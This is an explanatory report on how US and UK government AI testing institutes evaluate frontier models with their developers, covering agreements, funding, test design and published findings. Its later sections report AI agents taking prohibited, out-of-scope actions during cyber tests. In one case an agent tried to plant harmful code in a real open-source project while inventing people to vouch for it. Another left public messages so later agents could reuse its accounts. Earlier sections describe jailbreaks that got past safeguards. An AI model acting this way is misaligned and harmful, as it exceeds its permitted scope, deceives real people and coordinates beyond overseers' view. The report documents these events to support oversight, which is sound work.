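# Joint evaluation development between government AI testing institutes and frontier labs

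## What government testers need from AI developers, and what control over a test means

Government AI testing institutes measure what the most capable AI models can do and how well their safeguards hold up. The United States and the United Kingdom each run one. The institutes test models from frontier labs, called developers here, which are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of this work is pre-deployment testing, which evaluates a model before its public release. Developers take part voluntarily, because no law obliges them to hand over the model. They often supply tools and explanations too, and in some cases they write the test with the institute.

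Governments took up this work because they are responsible for managing some of the risks. A model that could help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a power grid is a national security matter whatever its developer thinks, and the developer has a financial stake in whether the model is found to be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for the institute's security work with companies: to help governments understand AI's risks, and to help leading developers strengthen their systems. The same staff do both jobs, though the first is an inspector's and the second is closer to a consultant's.

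The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) compares AI testing with car safety. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. It can also buy the cars from a dealer, whereas government testers cannot buy an unreleased AI model and must get access from its developer.

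### What each side needs from the other

Testers first need access to the model, which before release runs only on servers that the developer controls. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced in August 2024 that agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release.

Testers often also need a version of the model that the public will never see, with reduced or no safeguards. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Some are inside the model, which is trained to refuse certain requests. Others surround it, such as classifiers, separate systems that identify harmful text so that the developer can block it. If a protected model refuses to plan a break-in, the tester cannot tell whether it could have done so. That ability matters because attackers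 sometimes get past safeguards. Developers therefore "frequently" give the US testers such versions, according to NIST's May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

To test the safeguards themselves, a government team needs them switched on and needs to know how they work. The usual method is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. An attacker might work out a classifier's design over several months, but a government team with only a couple of weeks needs the developer to explain it. AISI credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing "non-public tooling and safeguard details".

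Testers also need computing time. Many tests now run the model as an agent, which carries out a long chain of steps without further prompting, and testers repeat each task because a model's behaviour varies between runs. The hardware for this is expensive. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives one indication of what model access is worth. OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new UK biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That laboratory is separate from the testing institute and will use AI to detect biological threats, but the sum is larger than three years of the institute's planned budget. Testers also need records of what an agent does at each step. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who has co-written a paper on agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether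 the agent had booked the right flight, and that a tester who does not see every step can miss a serious mistake.

In return, developers get help from evaluators with access to classified information on weapons and on what hostile states are attempting. A company can hire chemists and security researchers, but it cannot get this information on its own, and without it the company cannot determine the correct answers for some of the most important tests. The May 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments, and NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies.

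Developers also want people to believe what they report about their models. Each publishes a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, risks and testing, but readers discount these reports because the developer is selling the model. Findings from a government body make a card more credible. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities that the UK institute found. Private evaluation firms can add some of the same credibility, and the heads of both companies have promoted them, though the Associated Press notes that developers can limit those firms' access or drop them. OpenAI has nonetheless asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support.

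### The US centre, the UK institute and NNSA

The US centre has had three names in about three years. The government set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It was placed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). SSTI, a non-profit that follows technology policy, reported that the department also adjusted the centre's priorities so that it would serve as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing and collaborative research. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the name used since autumn 2026, which includes President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".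 The centre has kept its role as industry's point of contact under the new name.

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes the centre as a research unit that reports directly to the NIST director and has seventeen assignments under the president's AI Action Plan, including national security evaluations and voluntary standards. But in November 2026 the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that the centre's ties to the White House had grown closer and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office there. At the time, the centre had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

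The UK institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that studies what advanced AI can do and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks. It answers to ministers and, by Transformer's count, has more than three times as many staff as the US centre. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates cutting-edge models.

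The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation. Its budget is more than $20 billion a year, most of it for the weapons stockpile, and AI is a small part of its work. It matters to AI testing because it holds the classified knowledge needed to check a model's answers about nuclear weapons.

Neither institute has the legal power to block a release. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to the US centre, and the UK institute also lacks direct regulatory powers. The US centre still had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to put it into law, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Other parts of government can act, as the Commerce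 Department did in 2026 when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The centre appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer concludes that those evaluations had little influence on the decision.

Published accounts of the budgets differ. The Associated Press puts the US centre at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK figure, while Transformer says the UK institute has almost six times the funding of its US counterpart. Both are right, but Transformer counts about $15 million for the US centre that year because it includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund. Plans from the UK institute's parent department, DSIT (2025), give it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the four years after that. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts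 pounds at about $1.34. At that rate, £60 million is about $80 million, eight times the $10 million appropriation, and £66 million is about $88 million, or 5.9 times $15 million. I infer from this arithmetic that the two outlets used different UK years, but the loan is clearly the main reason for the gap. The $10 million figure better reflects the centre's regular income, while the $15 million figure includes the loan money it could also spend in 2026.

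HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the UK institute in October 2026, equal to two years of the institute's planned budget. Neither ratio includes this money. In the US, the House bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million.

### One test, eight decisions

Suppose a developer plans to release a model, and a government institute has two weeks to examine it.

Someone first has to pick a risk. Two weeks is too short to test for cyberattacks, biology, persuasion and the model's behaviour when unobserved, so the institute chooses cyberattacks. Its report will not cover the other risks, and some readers will mistake the omission for a good result.

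The institute then writes ten tasks, each a small practice network with a hidden flaw and a file to steal. Borrowing the developer's own tasks would have saved time, but those tasks might resemble material the model was trained on. The institute could instead have given the tasks to people with and without the model to measure uplift, the amount by which a model improves what a person can do compared with other available help. Methods for measuring uplift are still under discussion, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a request for public comment on a draft.

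The third choice is which version of the model to test. The final version is still in training, so the developer offers a copy from three weeks ago with its safeguards on. If that copy refuses four of the ten tasks, those four score zero, which reflects the safeguards rather than the model's ability. The institute asks for a copy without safeguards and gets one, but it is still the older version.

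Prompting effort is easy to overlook. The testers can type a plain instruction, or they can spend days building software that lets the model run commands, keep notes and recover from errors. Suppose the model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts at a task with the plain instruction and would succeed in 6 with the software. The testers keep the plain instruction because the two weeks are running out.

The last choice is the pass mark. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts at a task. Under a majority rule, which requires success in more than half of the attempts, the finding is that the model cannot do the task. Under an any-success rule, which requires only one success, the finding is that it can. If all ten tasks went this way, the same data would give a headline score of 0 out of 10 under the majority rule and 10 out of 10 under the any-success rule.

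The number of attempts also affects the result. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of success each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20 per cent for one attempt, 67 per cent for five and 89 per cent for ten. If one success is enough to pass the test, a tester with little computing time will therefore tend to rate the model as less capable. Whether one success should be enough depends on the threat. A criminal who can retry easily and can see when an attack has worked needs only one success, but a criminal whose first failure would alert the victim needs a model that succeeds most of the time.

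Someone then has to interpret the score. Ten out of ten on practice networks may be alarming, or it may mean that the model adds little to what criminals can already do with free tools against real networks defended by people. The institute might see the score as a reason to strengthen the safeguards before launch, while the developer might judge it to be below the level at which its own safety policy calls for delay.

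The next decision is how to word the findings, since "the model solved every task at least once" and "the model failed most attempts at every task" both accurately describe these results. The last decision is what to release and when: a full report before launch, a paragraph in the developer's system card, a summary three months later, or nothing. Withholding material can be justified, since a detailed account of a working attack would help attackers.

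These eight decisions fall under three kinds of control. Control over design is the power to decide what the test covers, which version of the model is tested, what access and time the testers get, and what the pass mark is. In the invented case, it includes every decision from the choice of risk to the choice between the majority rule and the any-success rule. Control over interpretation is the power to say what a result means for risk and for release. Control over publication is the power to release, delay, edit or withhold results. It includes the wording whenever one side may edit the other's draft, although a heavy enough edit also changes the interpretation.

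Different parties can hold different kinds of control over a test. An institute that writes every task may have no right to publish the score. It may also only share control over the design, as in the case above, where the developer picked the copy of the model and the deadline.

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. An overseer that relies on an industry for information, staff or standing can gradually adopt that industry's view of what counts as a problem, even without bribery. Joint test design raises the question of capture because a company with a product to sell helps make choices that can change a finding that its model can do something into a finding that it cannot, without anyone falsifying a result. An institute without legal powers also needs the company's goodwill to get access to its next model.

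## The US agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (the US centre's name until June 2025) announced its first testing agreements with AI developers, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. Each is a memorandum of understanding, a usually non-binding written statement of how two parties intend to cooperate. The centre has since renegotiated both, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

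### The memoranda of 2024

The agreements NIST announced covered access to major new models before and after release, and joint research on how to evaluate a model's abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The centre also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with the UK institute.

The announcement does not define a "major" model or specify who decides which models qualify. It sets no minimum period for testing, so a company could hand over a model two days before launch and still fit the description. It also does not specify who may publish the results or whether the company may read them first.

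The memoranda may settle these points, but NIST did not release the texts. A spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. That is a good reason to withhold launch schedules or the designs of unreleased models, but it is harder to see what a rival would gain from a clause on who approves a published result.

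Both companies welcomed the agreements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was important for such testing to happen "at a national level". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, that the work strengthened Anthropic's ability to identify and reduce risks. His comment presents the work as a service to the company, which is consistent with the plan for feedback.

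In June 2024, Anthropic gave the UK institute the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and the UK institute shared its results with the US centre under a memorandum between the two. The August agreements then gave the US centre its own access.

### The agreements of May 2026

When NIST announced the three new agreements on 5 May 2026, the centre had already become CAISI and renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the president's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

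The stated purpose changed between the 2024 and 2026 announcements. The 2024 announcement was about AI safety, and the promised feedback was on "potential safety improvements". The 2026 announcement does not contain the word "safety" and refers instead to national security, "voluntary product improvements" and the state of international AI competition. The tests may have changed less than the wording, because their main subjects in 2024 were already cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are national security matters. But a government that also wants to know how its companies compare with foreign ones can use the results for that purpose, which has little to do with whether a model is safe to release.

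The 2026 announcement gives more detail on how testing works. Developers "frequently" provide versions with weakened safeguards, but NIST does not say whether the agreements require them to. The agreements also support classified testing, whose questions outsiders cannot examine. A developer whose staff lack clearance may not be able to examine them either.

The US centre convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The announcement does not list the participating agencies or specify whether their feedback goes to the centre, the developers or both. The recipient affects who controls how test results are interpreted. An intelligence analyst who tells a developer that its model is too dangerous to release is acting more like a regulator than one who helps the centre improve an unrealistic test.

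NIST also said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. If all took place under the agreements, that is about two a month since August 2024. The count seems to include tests both before and after release, and NIST did not break it down by developer or subject. It therefore doesn't show how many of the companies' new models the centre examined before release.

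When the companies signed, it was unclear whether testing would remain voluntary. Axios noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering executive action on cybersecurity and advance clearance of new models. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic was already in talks with officials about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. The centre's director, Chris Fall, had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who was reportedly pushed out after four days.

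### What NIST's standard contracts can show

NIST is more open about a different contract, which some of the same companies sign. It runs a consortium to develop ways to measure AI. The founding members include Anthropic, Apple, Bank of America and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation (NIST, 2024). Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the US legal form for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside party. In slides, NIST told prospective members that "everyone signs the same one" and linked to an example from its cybersecurity centre. NIST has since renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, and new participants must still sign a CRADA.

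An agreement that has to suit both a bank and a trade union body probably doesn't specify how a government team handles one company's unreleased model. The form that NIST uses for ARIA, its programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems submitted by outside parties, is a closer comparison to the memoranda. The form is public and covers the transfer of software, access credentials and AI-generated data for research. NIST can therefore publish the terms on which it receives a company's model, at least when those terms are standard. Each company has its own memorandum, however, which may contain terms that the company negotiated.

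These contracts govern NIST's dealings with consortium members and ARIA participants. The withheld memoranda may have different terms on confidentiality, data ownership and review before publication. This includes Anthropic's memorandum, even though Anthropic is a consortium member.

### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Two technical reports that the US centre and the UK institute published in late 2024 give better evidence of how that year's agreements worked. The first appeared on 19 November and covers an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released on 22 October. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) notes that the two bodies had not previously shared results of parallel pre-deployment testing.

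The testing was only partly joint, since US AISI and UK AISI (2024) each ran their own tests and then worked together on method and interpretation. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes had access to the model for "a limited period", whose length the report does not specify. In that time, staff tried the model on practice tasks, checked the results for signs that something other than ability was holding it back, fixed the prompts and software, and then ran the full set.

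For biology, the US centre used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory work, written by outside researchers. It chose five of the eight categories and compared the model with PhD-level experts. The model did clearly worse than the experts at planning how to clone DNA, correcting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures, and about as well as they did at reading tables. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, the model scored well below the experts when it answered unaided, but slightly above them when the US centre let it run Python with standard biology packages. The second comparison was fairer because the experts had also been free to use tools.

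The UK institute ran biology tests too but did not publish the findings, and the report gives no reason.

Both bodies tested hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. The US centre used Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. The UK institute used 47 challenges, of which 15 came from a public competition and 32 were private tasks written by its own and outside experts. UK experts also rated each task by the skill a person would need. The lowest level was "technical non-expert", and higher levels included "apprentice", meaning one to three years of professional experience.

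The headline cyber scores use the any-success rule, with ten attempts at each task. On Cybench the upgraded Claude passed 13 of 40 tasks, or 32.5 per cent. The report also lists the success rate on each task, so readers can apply the majority rule instead. Claude succeeded in more than half its attempts on 10 tasks, or 25 per cent. The gap between the two scores is much smaller than in the previous section's invented example because Claude tended to solve a task nearly every time or not at all.

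UK staff also worked alongside the model on tasks it had failed, giving it hints to find out how much help it needed. In one hard task with three security flaws, Claude consistently found two but could not exploit the third, a cryptographic flaw, even with extra hints. This method is slow and hard to score, but it is closer to how a criminal would use the model.

To test AI development skills, the US centre used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public test in which the model must improve another AI model. The UK institute used its own suite of software and reasoning tasks, with just over half of the task types adapted from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

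The safeguard tests produced the worst results for Anthropic. The US centre sent the model harmful requests from a public dataset called HarmBench, first directly and then with four jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering. When it asked directly, 98 per cent of the responses got the lowest score for helpfulness, 1 out of 5. With each jailbreak, at least half scored 4 or 5. The UK institute also used a private set of requests it had written in consultation with the Home Office, the UK interior ministry. An attack it had built for the previous Claude got the new one to comply with 78 per cent of the HarmBench requests on the first try and 98 per cent within five. The UK institute concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious requests. Both bodies noted that earlier research had found other companies' models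 vulnerable too.

According to an appendix, the US centre graded responses with a non-public version of the same Claude model, trained by Anthropic to be helpful without refusing. The centre chose it because an ordinary model might refuse to grade the worst material. Anthropic therefore did supply a version without the usual refusals in 2024, though the report mentions it only as a grader and does not say whether anyone used it to test dangerous abilities. This also means that the company being tested had built part of the test. US staff checked the grader against 50 responses that they had scored by hand. It gave the same score on 32 and came within one point on 47.

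### The test of o1

OpenAI's o1 followed in December 2024, and the second report, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), uses many of the same tests but has no section on safeguards. One possible reason, which the report does not give, is that OpenAI had supplied an early version of o1 without all the protections planned for release, so testing its safeguards would have revealed little about the released product.

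The early version often made mistakes when calling software tools or formatting its output, a serious problem because most of the tests require a model to use tools. Staff adjusted their prompts, added ways for the model to recover from errors, and ran everything again. They still warned that a version better suited to tool use might score higher.

The effect may have been large on Bugged Tools, a task type in the UK tests in which the model must complete a job with tools that may be faulty. OpenAI wrote and published the task type. The o1 test version succeeded in 24 per cent of attempts, compared with 73 per cent for o1-preview, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. OpenAI's newer model is unlikely to have been that much worse at a task the company wrote itself. The trouble with tool calls is a better explanation, and it may have lowered other scores too.

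The table gives the main results from both reports, with the score of the best comparison model in brackets.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US cyber: Cybench, any success in ten attempts | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK cyber: non-expert tasks, any success in ten attempts | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| UK cyber: apprentice tasks, any success in ten attempts | 36% (29%) | 46% or 36% (46%) |
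| US AI development: MLAgentBench, average score | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK software engineering, average success | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK general reasoning, average success | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

o1 has two entries because the report gives its score as 46 per cent in the summary and 36 per cent in the results section. The higher figure would put o1 level with Claude, and the lower would put it behind. The summary is probably right, because the results section lists 13 apprentice tasks. Six successes out of 13 is 46 per cent and five is 38 per cent, so a score of 36 per cent does not fit.

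On Cybench, o1 solved every task that any other model had solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them had. In biology, the US centre found it weaker than human experts in four of the five LAB-Bench categories and about equal on tables. But o1 matched the experts on DNA cloning when the centre asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. The centre also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, which suggests that some of the earlier success had come from eliminating wrong options. The UK institute again withheld its biology findings.

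For this test, cyber specialists from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency read records of the model's attempts and gave the US centre their opinions on how realistic the tasks were and where the model was strong or weak. The report does not include these opinions, which would help readers judge what a score of 45 per cent on Cybench means for a real attack.

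Both reports include some of the same public models for comparison, so their results can also be used to check the tests themselves. The June 2024 version of Claude did not change between November and December, but its average on the eight MLAgentBench tasks scored in both reports fell from 44 per cent to 30 per cent. Between the two reports, the US centre raised the number of attempts from five to ten, raised the limit on each attempt from 60 messages to 100, and changed the rules for submitting an answer. Chance probably explains part of the fall, since results on some tasks varied widely between attempts. Still, the 14-point fall is larger than most of the gaps between competing models in the table.

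Such comparisons also depend on which model the testers work hardest on. In the November test, the institutes had tuned their software mainly for the two versions of Claude. They defended this as cautious, arguing that a test of whether the new model could do more harm than existing ones should give the new model every advantage. They also warned that small differences between models could therefore be arbitrary.

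### Who controlled the tests

The institutes chose the tasks, wrote or adapted the software and set the scoring rules. Neither report describes Anthropic or OpenAI as taking part in those decisions, although the testers borrowed public material by OpenAI. But test design also includes which version of the model is tested and how much time is allowed, and a company that runs an unreleased model on its own servers is well placed to decide both. The reports do not say who decided either. The version of o1 tested was a serious limitation, and readers cannot tell whether OpenAI had a better one available when testing began.

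The institutes state in both reports that their results do not indicate whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". They compare each model's scores with those of other models and human experts, but they name no score that would have been a reason to delay release. That left the decision to the companies. Both companies had the initial findings before they released their models, and Anthropic's included the finding that known attacks got past the safeguards. Neither the Claude report nor NIST's summary for general readers, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, says whether Anthropic changed anything in response.

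The missing memoranda matter most for publication. The institutes published under their own names and included results that a company would rather not see published, so Anthropic either had no veto over the Claude report or did not use it. Neither report says whether the developer read or commented on a draft. A company that receives initial findings before a release can learn its model's scores without seeing how a government will describe them.

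A right of review might let a company remove trade secrets, which would leave the findings intact, or it might let the company approve the conclusions, which would give it partial control over the government's report. Both published reports are consistent with either kind of review, or with none. They also cover only two models from 2024, and the agreements they were produced under have since changed.

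## The UK institute's voluntary access and its published findings

The UK government has published memoranda of understanding with three AI developers, whereas NIST withheld the US ones that cover testing. The UK memoranda deal mostly with other matters, such as AI tools for public services, and contain very little on how the UK AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) gets access to models or what it may publish about them. The institute's own reports are better evidence. In 2026 it described serious misbehaviour by named models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that September both companies reportedly stopped giving it their newest models for a few weeks.

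### The pledges of 2023

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations". Developers did their own safety research, but to no common standard.

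The companies made their pledge that November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The AI Security Institute wrote in a later progress report that Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and 11 countries had agreed there to collaborate on safety evaluations. The AI Safety Institute (2024) also used looser wording in a description of its approach to testing, writing that the companies "recognised the importance of collaborating". Under either wording, a company could keep the pledge without handing over every new model, or handing one over by a particular date.

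The institute soon gained some access to models. It announced in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing, according to its list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) dates Google DeepMind's part in the testing to November 2023. Anthropic provided Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and the joint reports with the US centre came out that winter. By October 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after, according to a written answer by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He described the testing as voluntary collaboration with developers.

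The institute cannot test every model, so it chooses models by estimating how dangerous they could be, based partly on the computing power used to train them and partly on how widely available they will be. It also needs the developer's agreement to test a closed model, but anyone can download an open-weight model without permission because its developer publishes the trained parameters. In July 2026 the institute reported that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks.

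### The three public memoranda

DSIT, the institute's parent department, signed the first memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025. Most of DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) concerns public services, start-ups and scientific research. One paragraph, on the institute, commits the two sides to keep researching what AI systems can do and the security risks they pose, and to work together on reducing those risks. The only data the memorandum mentions come from Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use the company's models.

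OpenAI followed in July. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) states that the two sides will improve understanding of capabilities and security risks, which "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. They may also explore joint safety research and develop safeguards together. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to do any of these things.

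DSIT's December *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) goes further. Under it, the company will give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models and exchange information on their abilities and effects, including signs that AI progress is speeding up. The memorandum mentions this access in a sentence on joint research but does not define it, so it could mean access to an unreleased model with its safeguards off or early use of a finished product.

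| | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models for testing | No terms | No terms | "Priority technical access", undefined |
| Data and information | Economic Index usage data | Possible programme for sharing technical information | Exchange of technical information; personal data only under a separate agreement |
| Joint research | Continues existing work | Possible | Planned |
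| Publication of test results | No terms | No terms | No terms |
| Legal force | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding; runs for 36 months |

The institute also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which it announced on the same day as DSIT's. According to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, it covers shared data and ideas, joint publications, and research on how to monitor a model's written reasoning. Isaac and Larter add that the company will share proprietary models. Co-authors normally have to agree on a text before it is published, so each side has something close to a veto. That is ordinary in research, but it would seriously limit a report about whether Google's latest model is dangerous. Both sides describe the research as additional to the existing model testing, so the promise of joint papers probably does not apply to test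 results.

All three DSIT memoranda also have a commercial side. OpenAI's covers tools for civil servants and possible investment in data centres, and Google's covers a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. DSIT therefore oversees testing of these companies' models while trying to get their products into government. Google's memorandum addresses part of this problem by stating that signing it will neither help nor harm the company's bids for contracts, but it has no similar clause on test findings.

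### The unpublished testing terms

Agreements other than the DSIT memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI seem to govern the testing, since the memoranda contain no terms on access. *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (Reuters, April 2026) reported that the institute had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models. Paul Sandle, a journalist, wrote in August that voluntary agreements gave it access before release. Both memoranda are "without prejudice to any binding agreements", but this is standard legal wording and does not show that binding agreements exist.

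Members of Parliament have learned little more. In January 2026 a member asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it tests or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

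The question was about models already on sale, for which the case for secrecy is weaker than for unannounced ones, and Google had disclosed its own cooperation without apparent harm. The policy also protects a company that refuses to take part, since the government will not confirm the refusal. In June 2026 a minister attributed the access to developers' respect for the institute (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). Respect helps, but it does not let the institute compel access if a company changes its mind.

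### What the institute publishes and withholds

Under the policy set out in the February 2024 document, the institute aims to publish "a select portion" of its results and withholds proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests, for example by training a model on the questions. It does not certify any system as safe, guarantee that its feedback is accurate or take responsibility for a company's decision to release. The AI Security Institute wrote separately that it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

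Each exception is reasonable, but the policy does not state who applies it. A developer usually knows best which details of its model are trade secrets, so the institute probably has to consult the company about some of them. As with the US memoranda, it is unclear whether the company may also review the conclusions. The 2024 document does not mention review by developers, and the institute's reports on Mythos Preview and the July 2026 incident do not say whether Anthropic or OpenAI read them before publication.

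### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and was sharing it with some of the world's largest technology companies so that they could fix weaknesses in their software before others found them. The AI Security Institute had early access to the model, according to *That Mythos moment what really happened and why it matters* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. After the announcement, the institute published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

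Institute staff designed the main test, a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at the institute's expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

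The institute reported the raw result, three successes in ten attempts, so readers can apply their own pass rule. The model would fail if a majority of attempts had to succeed, but pass if one success were enough. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, a standard 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 11 to 60 per cent. The institute also limited computing to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and expected the model to do better with more.

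The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial control system. It got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office computers, so the result shows little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

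The post does not specify which copy of the model the institute had or whether Anthropic had removed any safeguards, although it gives the number of attempts and the token limits for the other models in its comparison.

This report is not clear evidence that the institute can embarrass a partner, because the finding also suited Anthropic. The company had said publicly that its model was unusually powerful, and a government laboratory confirmed it. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reported that Liz Kendall, the cabinet minister responsible for the institute, used the result in an open letter to business leaders on 15 April. She wrote that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. Anthropic sells security tools, so it may not have minded that description.

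### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

Developers find it harder to welcome reports on how their models behave. On 21 July 2026 the institute reported that every model in its cyber tests had tried to cheat at least sometimes. Cheating meant taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

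The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, four days later, agents in one of the institute's own tests began acting against real people. Staff were comparing a new simulated network with an older one, using 122 runs across seven models. They had left the internet connection open so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. They had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which the institute can do as a trusted testing partner. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test.

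In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. The activity started on 25 July. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute found no evidence that the activity caused real-world harm.

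The overall rate of 10 runs in 122, about 8 per cent, combines very different models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The other five models took none in 44 runs. Even the rates for individual models need careful interpretation, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

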